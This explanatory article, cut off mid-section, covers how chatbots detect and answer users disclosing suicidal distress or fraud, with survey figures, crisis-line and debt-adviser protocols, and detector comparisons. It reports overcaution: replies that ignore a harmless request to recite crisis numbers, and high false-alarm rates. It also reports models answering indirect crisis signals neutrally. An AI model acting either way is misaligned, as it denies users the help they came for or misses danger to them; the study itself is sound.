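# How chatbots should recognise and respond to users who disclose distress or fraud

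## What people disclose to chatbots and why the reply matters

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary written or spoken language. Most requests are routine, such as help with an email or a question about a bill, but some messages reveal that a person is in serious emotional distress or has lost money to fraud. The chatbot's reply may be the first response that person gets. The companies that build and deploy chatbots, and increasingly regulators, have to work out how chatbots should recognise such messages and what they should do next.

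Two invented messages show the range of what people disclose to chatbots. One user writes: "I've put all my papers in order and my neighbour is taking the dog. Can you help me write something nice to my sister?" Another writes: "This morning my bank's security team had me move £4,000 to a safe account. Now nobody answers the number they gave me. Have I been stupid?"

A disclosure is anything a user says that reveals distress or fraud. The message about the dog is at most an implicit disclosure, one that only hints. Its writer may be about to move abroad, or may not expect to be alive next week. The message about the bank is an explicit disclosure because the user states the payment and the reason for doubting it, even without using the word "fraud". The question "Have I been stupid?" also hints at shame.

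Recognising an implicit disclosure depends on context. OpenAI's post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. If the dog's owner had written an hour before that nothing mattered any more, the request for help with a note would read differently. The earlier sign may even be in a separate conversation.

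Distress is emotional suffering, ranging from worry and shame to a crisis in which the user may be in danger. Fraud is the dishonest taking of money or information. A scam is a type of fraud in which the criminal deceives the victim into making a payment or handing over information. In other types, the criminal acts without the victim's consent, for example by using a stolen card number. The difference matters for the reply because scam victims often feel to blame for having paid or handed over the information themselves. A scam may also still be under way when the victim describes it, and the victim may still half believe the scammer.

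### Three kinds of chatbot

General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, discuss almost any subject. An assistant relies mainly on what the user has typed, sometimes with notes from earlier conversations. It usually cannot see the user's bank account or check who is writing. It can talk at any length, explain the options, and point to services. Anthropic, for example, shows some Claude users a banner with crisis helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of such services in more than 170 countries. The banner is a referral, so the user still has to make the call.

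Companion chatbots play a friend or partner in a continuing relationship. After months of daily conversation, a companion may have a detailed record of the user's moods and relationships, which should make a change for the worse easier to detect. It has no more practical power than a general assistant, but its replies may influence the user more because the user is attached to it.

The boundary between companion and general-purpose chatbots is loose. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), based on the same YouGov survey, puts the share of these users who had turned to their bot about finances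 at 41%. A companion designed to handle loneliness but not fraud would be unprepared for a good part of what its users talk about.

A customer-service bot serves one firm's customers. A bank's bot may run inside a logged-in account, with access to the customer's name, balance and recent payments. If the bank has built the connection, the bot can freeze a card or pass the customer straight to a member of the fraud team who already has the facts (a warm transfer). A general assistant that receives the message about the £4,000 can only urge the user to contact the bank at once, while the bank's own bot may be able to start the process. But customer-service bots have a narrow range. Their designers expect questions about overdrafts and lost cards, and may have planned nothing for a customer who mentions, partway through such a question, that they don't want to go on living.

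### How common these disclosures are

For distress, the most useful figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied a model update that October. OpenAI estimated the share of users active in a given week whose conversations contained certain signs:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
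| Possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy) | 0.07% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

Even small percentages of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. Based on 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society put the suicide figure at 1.2 million people a week and the figure for psychosis or mania at 560,000. OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that draws on Bloomberg. The same shares would then give about 1.8 million and 840,000. This assumes that the shares have not changed for a year, but OpenAI warned at the outset that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

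The figures have other limits. OpenAI counted signs in text, which are not diagnoses. One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. The conversations are so rare that a small change in how OpenAI measures them changes the result a good deal. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators, so it would exclude the message about the dog. OpenAI separately counted messages, and 0.05% of them contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. None of the rows covers ordinary grief, worry or shame, so the share of users who disclose distress in the wider sense must be larger, probably much larger.

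Fraud figures come from crime and consumer reports, not from chat logs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 with losses of $15.9 billion, according to its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). A year earlier the totals were 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion. Investment scams made up about half of the 2025 losses. Most victims never report. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It has estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, but that is an upper figure and depends heavily on how many victims one assumes did not report.

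TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives the FBI's total for 2025 as about $20.9 billion lost to online scams and cybercrime. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, points out that the FBI's and FTC's data overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

Much of the fraud in Britain and Singapore depends on the victim deciding to pay, and a conversation could in principle change that decision. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that the banking trade body UK Finance recorded losses of £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier. Payments that victims made themselves (authorised push payment fraud) accounted for £316 million of this, up 22%, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. In Singapore, total scam losses fell from over S$500 million in the first half of 2025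 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, but Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reports that eight in ten victims had handed over the money themselves.

The amounts people lose to fraud vary widely. UK Finance (2026) reports that purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of the 248,070 authorised payment cases in 2025 but cost £118.1 million in total, or roughly £670 per case. Investment fraud took £221.5 million from far fewer people. A chatbot will therefore receive many disclosures about small losses, such as the price of missing concert tickets, and a few about the loss of someone's life savings.

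It is less clear how often people disclose fraud to chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, "scam checks" account for around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month. These messages come from people asking whether something is a scam, and many of them will have lost nothing.

### Why people confide in a machine

Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, commissioned the pollster Opinium to survey 2,000 UK adults in July 2026. It found that 17% had told a chatbot something personal that they had never told anyone else, including 35% of 18- to 34-year-olds. When Opinium asked what would make people more likely to confide in a chatbot than in a person, the most common answers were its availability day or night (22%) and privacy and anonymity (20%), while 18% said that it would not judge them and 12% that they did not want to burden the people in their lives. The survey also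 found that 15% had asked a chatbot for financial advice and 11% for mental health advice.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a sample of one million Claude conversations were requests for personal guidance, and 11% of those were about personal finance. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Advice to "speak to an expert" gives such a user very little unless the expert is free and the reply includes a way to contact them.

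Two surveys suggest that chatbots have not replaced friends. The Star's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, commissioned by France's privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. It found that 68% found it easy to discuss personal issues with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with chatbots, 49% with healthcare professionals and 37% with psychologists. In Uswitch's poll, 21% of people who had used AI for advice said they now confided more in friends and family, and 16% said they confided less.

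Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were more likely to say chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than to say they help. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). These are opinions about other people's use and provide little evidence of its effects, but they suggest that some people who confide in chatbots do so with reservations.

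### How fraud and distress feed each other

People who have been defrauded are often also distressed, so the two kinds of disclosure are hard to separate into one problem for clinicians and another for banks. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that links scams to anxiety, depression, shame, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and withdrawal from other people. Victims often feel the emotional harm more intensely than the financial harm, and some have suicidal thoughts. AP and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 American victims for an investigation carried by Fortune as *'What a fool I was'* (2026). Several said they had contemplated suicide, and two had attempted it.

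Distress also makes people more vulnerable to fraud, because it gives scammers more emotional motives to use and leaves people less able to step back and check. Chanenson and colleagues list financial need, loneliness and upheavals in life among the circumstances that scammers exploit. Their paper's title quotes someone who needed a job so badly that the warning signs were not enough to stop them. For their own study, they analysed 405 posts on the discussion site Reddit from people seeking help with 12 types of scam, and found that scammers appealed to five emotional motives: fear, guilt and goodness, trust, hope, and belonging.

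The study cannot show how common any motive is, because people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample and the researchers selected posts for variety. It is also often hard to tell how much of a victim's depression came before the fraud. For a chatbot's reply, which came first matters less than the fact that the user is dealing with both. The same researchers sort what people want into sensemaking (is this a scam?), guidance, emotional support and action by someone else, such as a bank. The user who moved £4,000 and asked "Have I been stupid?" plausibly wants all four. A reply that only lists steps for recovering the money doesn't answer that question, while one that only offers sympathy doesn't help recover the money and may leave the rest of the user's savings at risk. In the bank-impersonation scams that the FTC (2026) describes, victims move money to "protect" it, and their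 losses are often limited only by how much they have.

### Missing a disclosure and overreacting to an ordinary message

A chatbot can go wrong by missing a disclosure. It might help the dog's owner write a warm note to the sister and correct the spelling, but never ask how the owner is. It might tell the bank customer how long transfers take to arrive, as though the transfer were genuine. The harm in such cases can be permanent, and treating the situation as normal makes that harm a little more likely.

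The opposite error is to overreact. If the dog's owner really is moving abroad, a reply that ignores the request and recites a crisis number is useless and may well be insulting. It can do more harm to someone who is low but in no danger, because it denies them what they came for. If people confide in chatbots partly to avoid judgement, an alarmed or formulaic reply gives them a reason to say less next time, including when the danger is real. With fraud, a false alarm may lead a user to abandon a legitimate job offer or accuse an honest partner. People who get repeated false alarms also learn to ignore real warnings.

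Developers cannot eliminate both missed cases and false alarms, and the rarity of serious cases makes the choice between them harder. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories) screens a million weekly users for suicide risk, and 1,500 of them are real cases, in line with OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. Suppose also that it catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both rates are hypothetical and generous. The classifier would catch 1,350 people and miss 150, but it would also flag 9,985 people who are not at risk. Only about 12% of its alarms would be real, a share known as its precision.

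OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in its own measurements, where it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. A stricter threshold would prevent many of the 9,985 false alarms but add to the 150 missed cases. Where a life may be at stake, a missed case can do so much more harm than a false alarm that a fair number of false alarms is acceptable. The chatbot's response should therefore also suit people who don't need it, who in this example are seven out of eight of those who get it. A short, kind question about how the person is doing is little burden to them, and the answer may show whether they need help.

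## How trained crisis workers and fraud advisers handle a disclosure

Counsellors on the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the main American crisis line, ask about suicide whenever someone makes contact. The line is free and takes calls, texts and web chats. More than 200 independent centres answer them, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The centres' rules are public and show fairly exactly what a trained person does when someone discloses distress.

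### The steps of a crisis conversation

Counsellors begin by building rapport, because the later steps need the person's cooperation. The 988 Lifeline's guide for centres, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, describes this as forming an alliance in which the person helps to secure their own safety. Building that alliance takes deliberate effort over the phone or by text.

Counsellors should ask about suicide within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages into a text conversation. They may use their own words, but they have to find out whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Asking about the past few days helps people who will talk about earlier thoughts before current ones. Counsellors ask about harm today to find out whether it is safe to go on talking or the person needs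 help at once.

The 988 Lifeline justifies asking everyone about suicide by pointing out that they have contacted a suicide prevention service. That reason does not apply to a chatbot that people mostly use for emails and bills. For the user who has found a home for the dog, the reason to ask has to come from the message.

If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment to judge how soon they might act. It covers the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability to act, and their "buffers", which are things that hold them back, such as people they love or plans for the future. The 988 Lifeline defines risk as imminent when the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone intervenes. Someone can think about suicide for years without meeting that definition, and needs a different response from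 someone who intends to die tonight. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to use the least invasive step that can keep the person safe, and allows them to send emergency services without the person's agreement only as a last resort.

The counsellor and the person also agree a safety plan, a short list of what the person will do if suicidal thoughts return. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, list the six parts of the standard version:

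1. warning signs that suicidal thoughts are likely
2. things the person can do alone to cope
3. people and places that offer distraction
4. people who can give further help
5. emergency services and contacts
6. ways to make the home safer

The person has to supply most of the contents, since a counsellor cannot know which friend will pick up the phone at midnight.

In practice counsellors use the plan loosely. Shields and colleagues surveyed 97 staff at Missouri's 988 centres and interviewed 28 of them. On average, staff rated safety planning at least 4.3 out of 5 for how appropriate, feasible and acceptable it was. But one interviewee thought most colleagues chose their favourite parts, and another did not insist that callers write anything down. Some callers grew nervous when the conversation reached emergency procedures, because they took "emergency" to mean hospital. The researchers note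 that most evidence for safety plans comes from settings where a clinician already has a relationship with the patient, and that evidence from crisis lines is lacking. A chatbot that worked through the same six parts would be even further from the conditions in which researchers have tested them.

The conversation ends with an offer of follow-up. Under Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), a person who consents should receive at least two further contacts. If the person does not answer, the centre should try at least three times, including once on a different day. On each call the counsellor checks how the person is, reassesses the risk of suicide and reviews the safety plan.

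People who receive such calls tend to value them. *988's Vital Missing Piece*, by the crisis service provider Behavioral Health Link, cites a figure from the US communications regulator that nearly 80% of people who had follow-up calls said the calls stopped them from killing themselves. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, about 68% of research participants believed that a check-in with a researcher had reduced their suicidal thinking to some extent. Both figures are based on people's own judgement of what helped them, so they don't show what would have happened without the calls.

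### Evidence that asking does not plant the idea

Some professionals hesitate to ask about suicide because they fear putting the thought into someone's head. *Practitioners' perspective* reports that several people who care for cancer patients had this fear. One rejected the belief on a questionnaire but voiced it in an interview.

Research gives little support to the fear that asking about suicide causes suicidal thoughts. The 2014 review *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* found no study in which asking led to a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled results from 13 articles and also found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* provides the most informative comparison, combining eight studies of people who were asked and people who were not. The groups did not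 differ significantly in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, other self-injury or distress, either immediately or later. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a similar result for repeated screening of children aged 8 to 12.

These are averages, and a few people may react differently. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* concerns people at particularly high risk who repeatedly answered short questionnaires about suicidal thoughts in daily life. Some reported that the questionnaires strengthened the thoughts or even brought them on. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to planning or suicidal behaviour. These findings suggest that a chatbot can still ask about suicidal thoughts once, but should not repeat the question mechanically.

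*How to Ask About Suicide?* notes that more than a dozen papers agree that asking is safe, but that researchers know much less about how to ask. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016), in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, describe the same gap. They also cite a British finding that staff had classed most of the people who later took their own lives as "low risk" at their final contact with mental health services. This may be partly because low-risk patients far outnumber the rest. Even so, when a user answers "no", a chatbot should treat the risk as lower but not absent, especially if later messages suggest otherwise.

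### How advisers respond to debt and fraud

Staff at banks, lenders and debt collectors also hear disclosures, often during calls about something else. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and the Money Advice Trust, a British charity, developed protocols to help them (Timpson, 2020). The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* includes one of these, TEXAS, for people who collect public debts in the UK.

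| Letter | Step | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| T | Thank | Thanks the customer for the information, which will help the organisation take their situation into account |
| E | Explain | Tells the customer why the organisation wants the information, how it will use it and who will see it |
| X | Explicit consent | Asks permission to write the information down and keep it |
| A | Ask | Finds out how the situation affects the customer's finances and communication, and whether anyone helps them |
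| S | Signpost | Refers the customer to a specialist team or an outside service |

Thanking the customer matters because staff may be the first people to hear the story, as the charity Surviving Economic Abuse (2021) reminds them. Consent matters because telling one person something is different from having it put on file. One consumer whom Fitch (2022) quotes made that distinction and expected the firm to ask before recording anything. A good record spares the customer from repeating the story to the next member of staff.

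When staff need more detail, they can use IDEA, which stands for impact, duration, experiences and assistance. Impact means what the situation stops the customer from doing or makes harder. Duration matters because someone who has been ill for years may need different arrangements from someone who lost a job last week. Experiences covers whether the problem has happened before and whether it comes and goes. Assistance means any care, support or treatment the customer already has. An adviser can use these headings without knowing anything about the customer's condition.

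Both protocols suit debt better than a fraud in progress, since neither has a step for money that is still moving. For the customer who sent £4,000 to a "safe account" this morning, the adviser would have to stop further payments before giving explanations or asking background questions. The case of Brian Glick, who lost $575,000 to an online scammer, shows the risk of delay. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Scams in the US are at a record high* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE, reports that the cryptocurrency company Tether said his money had moved and mixed with other funds within hours of the theft. When the FBI later asked for a freeze, Tether said it could not do it.

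The next loss may also come from a different criminal. Chris Scott, a casino dealer in Arizona, lost $400,000 to a man she met on a dating site. She then searched online for help and paid $23,000 to three fake companies that promised to recover the money. A warning about recovery scams in her first conversation with an official might have prevented that second loss. Sometimes officials contact victims first. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies and phones people whom scammers are currently defrauding. A former FBI official told AP and FRONTLINE that the operation had stopped about 8,500 people from falling for scams in almost two years.

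Advisers also need to keep blame out of their questions. Louise Baxter, who serves on a British government fraud task force, told the same reporters that nobody would ask a victim why they "fell for" a mugging. Victims of romance fraud need particular care. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023) describes a "double hit", in which the victim loses both the money and the relationship.

When a customer starts talking about suicide on a call about money, staff can follow the debt toolkit's BLAKE protocol: breathe, listen, ask, keep the customer safe, and end with a summary. They tell the customer that their safety comes first and that the money can wait. The protocol helps debt collectors, who aren't counsellors, manage the conversation until they refer the customer to someone else, which they can do at any point. A bank's chatbot will rarely have more than this to offer and could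 follow much the same plan.

### What the steps need besides words

A chatbot can thank a user, listen, explain and ask a direct question. Other steps that a human worker takes depend on abilities the chatbot may lack.

| Step | What the worker relies on | What a chatbot may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Following up | A phone number, permission to call and an agreed time | Any way to make contact if the user stops writing |
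| Judging serious danger | A supervisor who can advise during the conversation | A person to consult before replying |
| Checking that help arrived | Working links with local emergency services | Any means of knowing whether the user got help |
| Stopping a payment | Access to the customer's account | Access, unless the bank has built the connection |
| Recording the disclosure | A case file that colleagues can read | A record that reaches the people who will help next |

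Consulting a supervisor is probably the hardest of these practices for a general assistant to imitate. Each 988 centre must have a supervisor available whenever it is open, and advice from a colleague of equal rank is not enough. A supervisor must also review any decision to request emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether a less invasive approach could have worked. A chatbot's developers can also review conversations afterwards, but that doesn't give the user a second opinion during the conversation.

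These gaps should limit what a chatbot promises. A counsellor can offer to call tomorrow because their centre can make the call. If a chatbot that cannot call makes the same offer, someone at risk may wait for a call that never comes.

### How far people meet the standard

The 58 American fraud victims in an AP and FRONTLINE investigation were often treated much worse than protocols prescribe. Many faced ridicule from friends and family, pressure from banks and dismissive police, according to FRONTLINE's *Most Scam Victims Get No Help and Some End Up Losing More* (2026). Police told Simon, a widower who had lost $800,000, to "kiss that money goodbye". Scott went to her local FBI office four times and learned only that she could file a complaint online. She filed one and heard nothing back. Debra Fox, who lost $58,000 in a romance scam, recalled a bank representative telling her that she would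 be responsible for any fraud linked to her accounts. Only one of the 58 got any money back, and she had to sue her bank.

Heavy caseloads explain some of this. The FBI receives nearly 3,000 internet crime complaints a day, and Donna Gregory, a retired FBI unit chief, estimated that it can investigate only 10–12% of them. She said staff learn to ignore their empathy. The 58 are not a representative sample, since they agreed to talk to journalists and some had lost fortunes. The police and banks also mostly declined to comment on individual cases. Still, the accounts suggest that a user whom a chatbot sends to the police or a bank may not be treated kindly there.

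British customers described their financial firms more favourably. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of customers in vulnerable circumstances, which can include illness, bereavement or poor financial literacy. *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) reports that 74% of those who had told their firm about their situation said staff asked the right questions. Fewer said the firm acted to provide the support they needed (58%) or that it "cared" (57%). Staff therefore seem to have been better at asking about customers' situations than at providing support.

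Those ratings come only from the 42% of people who spoke up. Embarrassment was the most common reason the FCA lists for staying silent, at 37%. The survey does not measure how firms treat fraud victims specifically. But four in ten customers found firms' action inadequate, so that standard should not be hard for a bank's chatbot to match. Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025) reports that Chris Fitch of the Money Advice Trust thought the more significant finding was that most firms could not monitor or act on outcomes for vulnerable customers.

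Crisis lines vary as well. For *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues, 2016), observers listened to 241 calls at ten Californian hotlines. According to RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, most call-takers built good rapport, and nearly half of callers were less distressed by the end. But centres differed considerably in how consistently their staff asked about current risk, earlier suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The calls predate the 988 Lifeline's present rules. *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) gathered accounts from close to 50 counsellors and found disparities in training, which matter because centres may hire people with no relevant education. Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) notes variation in how counsellors respond to callers at imminent risk.

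Some people never reach a counsellor. According to GAO, the share of calls answered in September 2025 ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in others. Since the line launched in July 2022, the monthly average wait for a reply to a text has ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. National backup centres have answered most texts and chats, and their counsellors know less about services near the person.

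The evidence that these conversations work is encouraging but weak. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone lines, and in all of them suicidal distress fell after the call. But *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found only two randomised trials. Most of the other studies had no comparison group, and some callers would have grown calmer without the call. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* tested extra training for counsellors in motivational interviewing, a technique for helping people find their own reasons to change. Users improved about as much with or without the training, and the counsellors' experience did not explain the results. Nobody yet knows which parts of a crisis conversation help, so this research gives chatbot designers little basis for choosing which steps to keep.

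## Recognising distress in a conversation

A general assistant cannot ask every user about suicide the way a 988 counsellor does, so it has to notice signs of distress in what the user writes.

Some statements, such as "I want to kill myself", need little interpretation, though typing habits can make even a plain statement hard for software to read. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used 900 simulated crisis messages to test a detector made by the health company Verily. The messages were written to match the way people type, so 57% contained mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation, and 43% used texting shorthand. Some used slang, such as "unalive" for "kill".

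Other messages only imply distress. "They'd all manage fine without me" mentions neither death nor sadness, and might come from a manager about to go on holiday. Similarly, a worried parent, a novelist and a person at risk may all ask the same factual question about something dangerous, in identical words. As with the dog owner's note, a chatbot can tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation.

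Signs can also build up slowly. Someone who is tired of their job in March, tired of everything in May and no longer talking about the summer in June may never send a single alarming message. Even experts differ about when such a conversation becomes worrying, so a detector has no exact moment to identify. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists read 662 simulated conversations, most of which contained a risk of self-harm or violence. Where more than one psychologist saw a risk, they picked the same message as its starting point in 61% of conversations and were more than one message apart in 25%.

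### What experts count as a crisis

Developers have to decide what a detector should look for before they build it. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, defines six categories of crisis, developed with psychologists, practitioners and academics who had experienced mental illness. The table draws on the fuller definitions in an earlier version (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025). The last column shows how a language model later sorted 2,044 test messages.

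| Category | What the user describes | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of wanting to die, with or without a plan | 380 |
| Anxiety crisis | Sudden, intense panic or a feeling of losing control | 177 |
| Self-harm | Deliberately injuring themselves without intending to die | 139 |
| Substance abuse or withdrawal | Acute distress linked to using or giving up a substance | 77 |
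| Violent thoughts | Recurring ideas or urges about harming others | 21 |
| Risk-taking behaviours | Conduct that could put them in danger | 19 |
| No crisis | None of the above | 1,231 |

To see whether models could apply these categories, the researchers gave the same 206 messages to four experts and three models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

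Of the models, gpt-4o-mini agreed most with the experts, with an average κ of 0.645, ahead of gpt-5-nano (0.631) and llama-4-scout (0.581). The experts averaged only 0.553 with one another. If the experts' habits differ slightly, a model whose answers fall near the middle will agree with each of them more often than they agree among themselves, so the higher κ doesn't show that gpt-4o-mini is a better judge. Its agreement ranged from 0.538 with one expert to 0.780 with another.

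Raters disagreed mostly about whether a message showed a crisis or ordinary trouble. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another expert called it no crisis about half the time. Between gpt-4o-mini and the experts, the figure was 42%. For risk-taking, it was 36% between experts and 52% between the model and the experts. Raters rarely confused the other categories. Developers can therefore expect more reliable labels for suicidal thoughts than for anxiety crises. They should distrust a near-perfect score for detecting anxiety crises, because the experts who supply the right answers disagree so often.

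The larger test set has weaknesses as evidence about detection. It relies on gpt-4o-mini's own labels. The researchers also joined each user's messages together and left out the chatbot's replies, so the test set cannot show whether a model detects a change over time. About 40% of its messages were crises. Arnaiz-Rodriguez says this mix resembles real life, but the messages came from mental health datasets. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

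### Four ways to detect distress

The simplest detector searches for words and phrases on a list. Keyword rules like this need very little computing power, and anyone can see which phrase raised an alarm. But they would miss people who don't use a listed phrase, such as the dog's owner, and would flag harmless remarks like "this commute is killing me". A longer list catches more people in danger but also raises more false alarms.

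In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the clarity of rules without depending on the user's exact words. A language model answered fifteen factual questions about each exchange, such as how distressed the user was, and a text search checked whether the reply contained an American crisis or emergency number. Fixed rules settled by two trainee clinical psychologists then turned these facts into a verdict. Reviewers can trace every verdict to a named rule and the facts behind it.

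The system also raised many false alarms. When the model was unsure of a fact, the system assumed the more dangerous answer. Its false-alarm rate for crises was 48.1%, against 28.4% when the same language model read the rules and gave its own verdict. The researchers also tried the system on 500 borderline health questions that most safety models rated harmless. After a revision, the share of replies it would have blocked rose from 6% to 16%, or 50 more replies. The clinicians' changes to the rules accounted for a net six of those, and new wording in the questions put to the model accounted for the rest, so even with clear rules, the system's reliability depends on how well the model reads the message.

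A separate classifier can recognise phrases that nobody thought to put on a list. It is often a small, fast model that runs beside the chatbot, and developers can test and adjust it without changing how the chatbot talks. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, compared Verily's filter with two general safety models on two sets of messages:

| Detector | Verily's messages: sensitivity / specificity | NVIDIA's messages: sensitivity / specificity |
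|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% / 99.2% | 98.2% / 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% / 99.9% | 88.2% / 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's safety model | 75.9% / 75.6% | 90.7% / 88.6% |

Verily's messages included crises such as abuse, neglect and psychosis, which the general models do not fully cover, so the comparison on that set favours Verily. Comparing the Verily filter's results across the two sets is more informative. On the messages from NVIDIA, it still caught nearly every crisis, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless messages, up from less than 1% on Verily's own set. All the messages were in English, and each came without a surrounding conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time could not connect the note to the sister with what the user wrote an hour before.

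The model that writes the replies can read the whole conversation and interpret hints, so relying on its judgement takes little extra computation. But that judgement does not always affect what it writes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that models sometimes gave neutral, factual answers to indirect requests that they could label as signs of crisis. Long conversations are also harder. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

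A new release can also make the replying model worse. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the model's standing instructions in the Claude app. A company that relies only on the replying model has to repeat its tests with every update.

The fourth approach is to have another model review the whole conversation, during or after it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash already had a separate risk classifier, and the model that wrote its replies also checked for risk. The reviewing model read each conversation four times, and clinicians checked the conversations that it flagged but the classifier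 had not.

The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the replying model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three concerned self-harm. The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that the reviewing model flagged. It therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases in that group, a figure that assumes all 456 were real.

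One user's messages show why Ash's classifier and its replying model missed different things. The user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they felt to acting. When they later used only the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they didn't mention self-harm explicitly. The replying model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

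Whole-conversation review costs more than the other approaches, partly because people have to check the results. In September 2025, the clinicians looked at every conversation that the reviewing model had flagged in at least one of its four readings. They could not keep up with the false alarms, so for the December conversations the team required a flag in three of the four readings. A review done after the user has left can help developers find faults, but it cannot improve the reply that the user received.

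Areias and colleagues used two models to detect risk during a conversation. A fast classifier read each new message together with all the earlier ones, and a slower reasoning model checked whether each alarm had been triggered by metaphor, exaggeration or an account of past events. The system found 92% of the unsafe conversations, but only 57% of the individual messages that psychologists had marked as risky. In 35% of the unsafe conversations, its first alarm came at least one message late. Some of that delay reflects disagreement among the psychologists about where the risk began. Even a one-message delay can matter, though, because the user may have asked for something dangerous in the message the system missed.

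### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the detector and also on how common the danger is:

precision = (sensitivity × share at risk) ÷ [(sensitivity × share at risk) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share at risk)]

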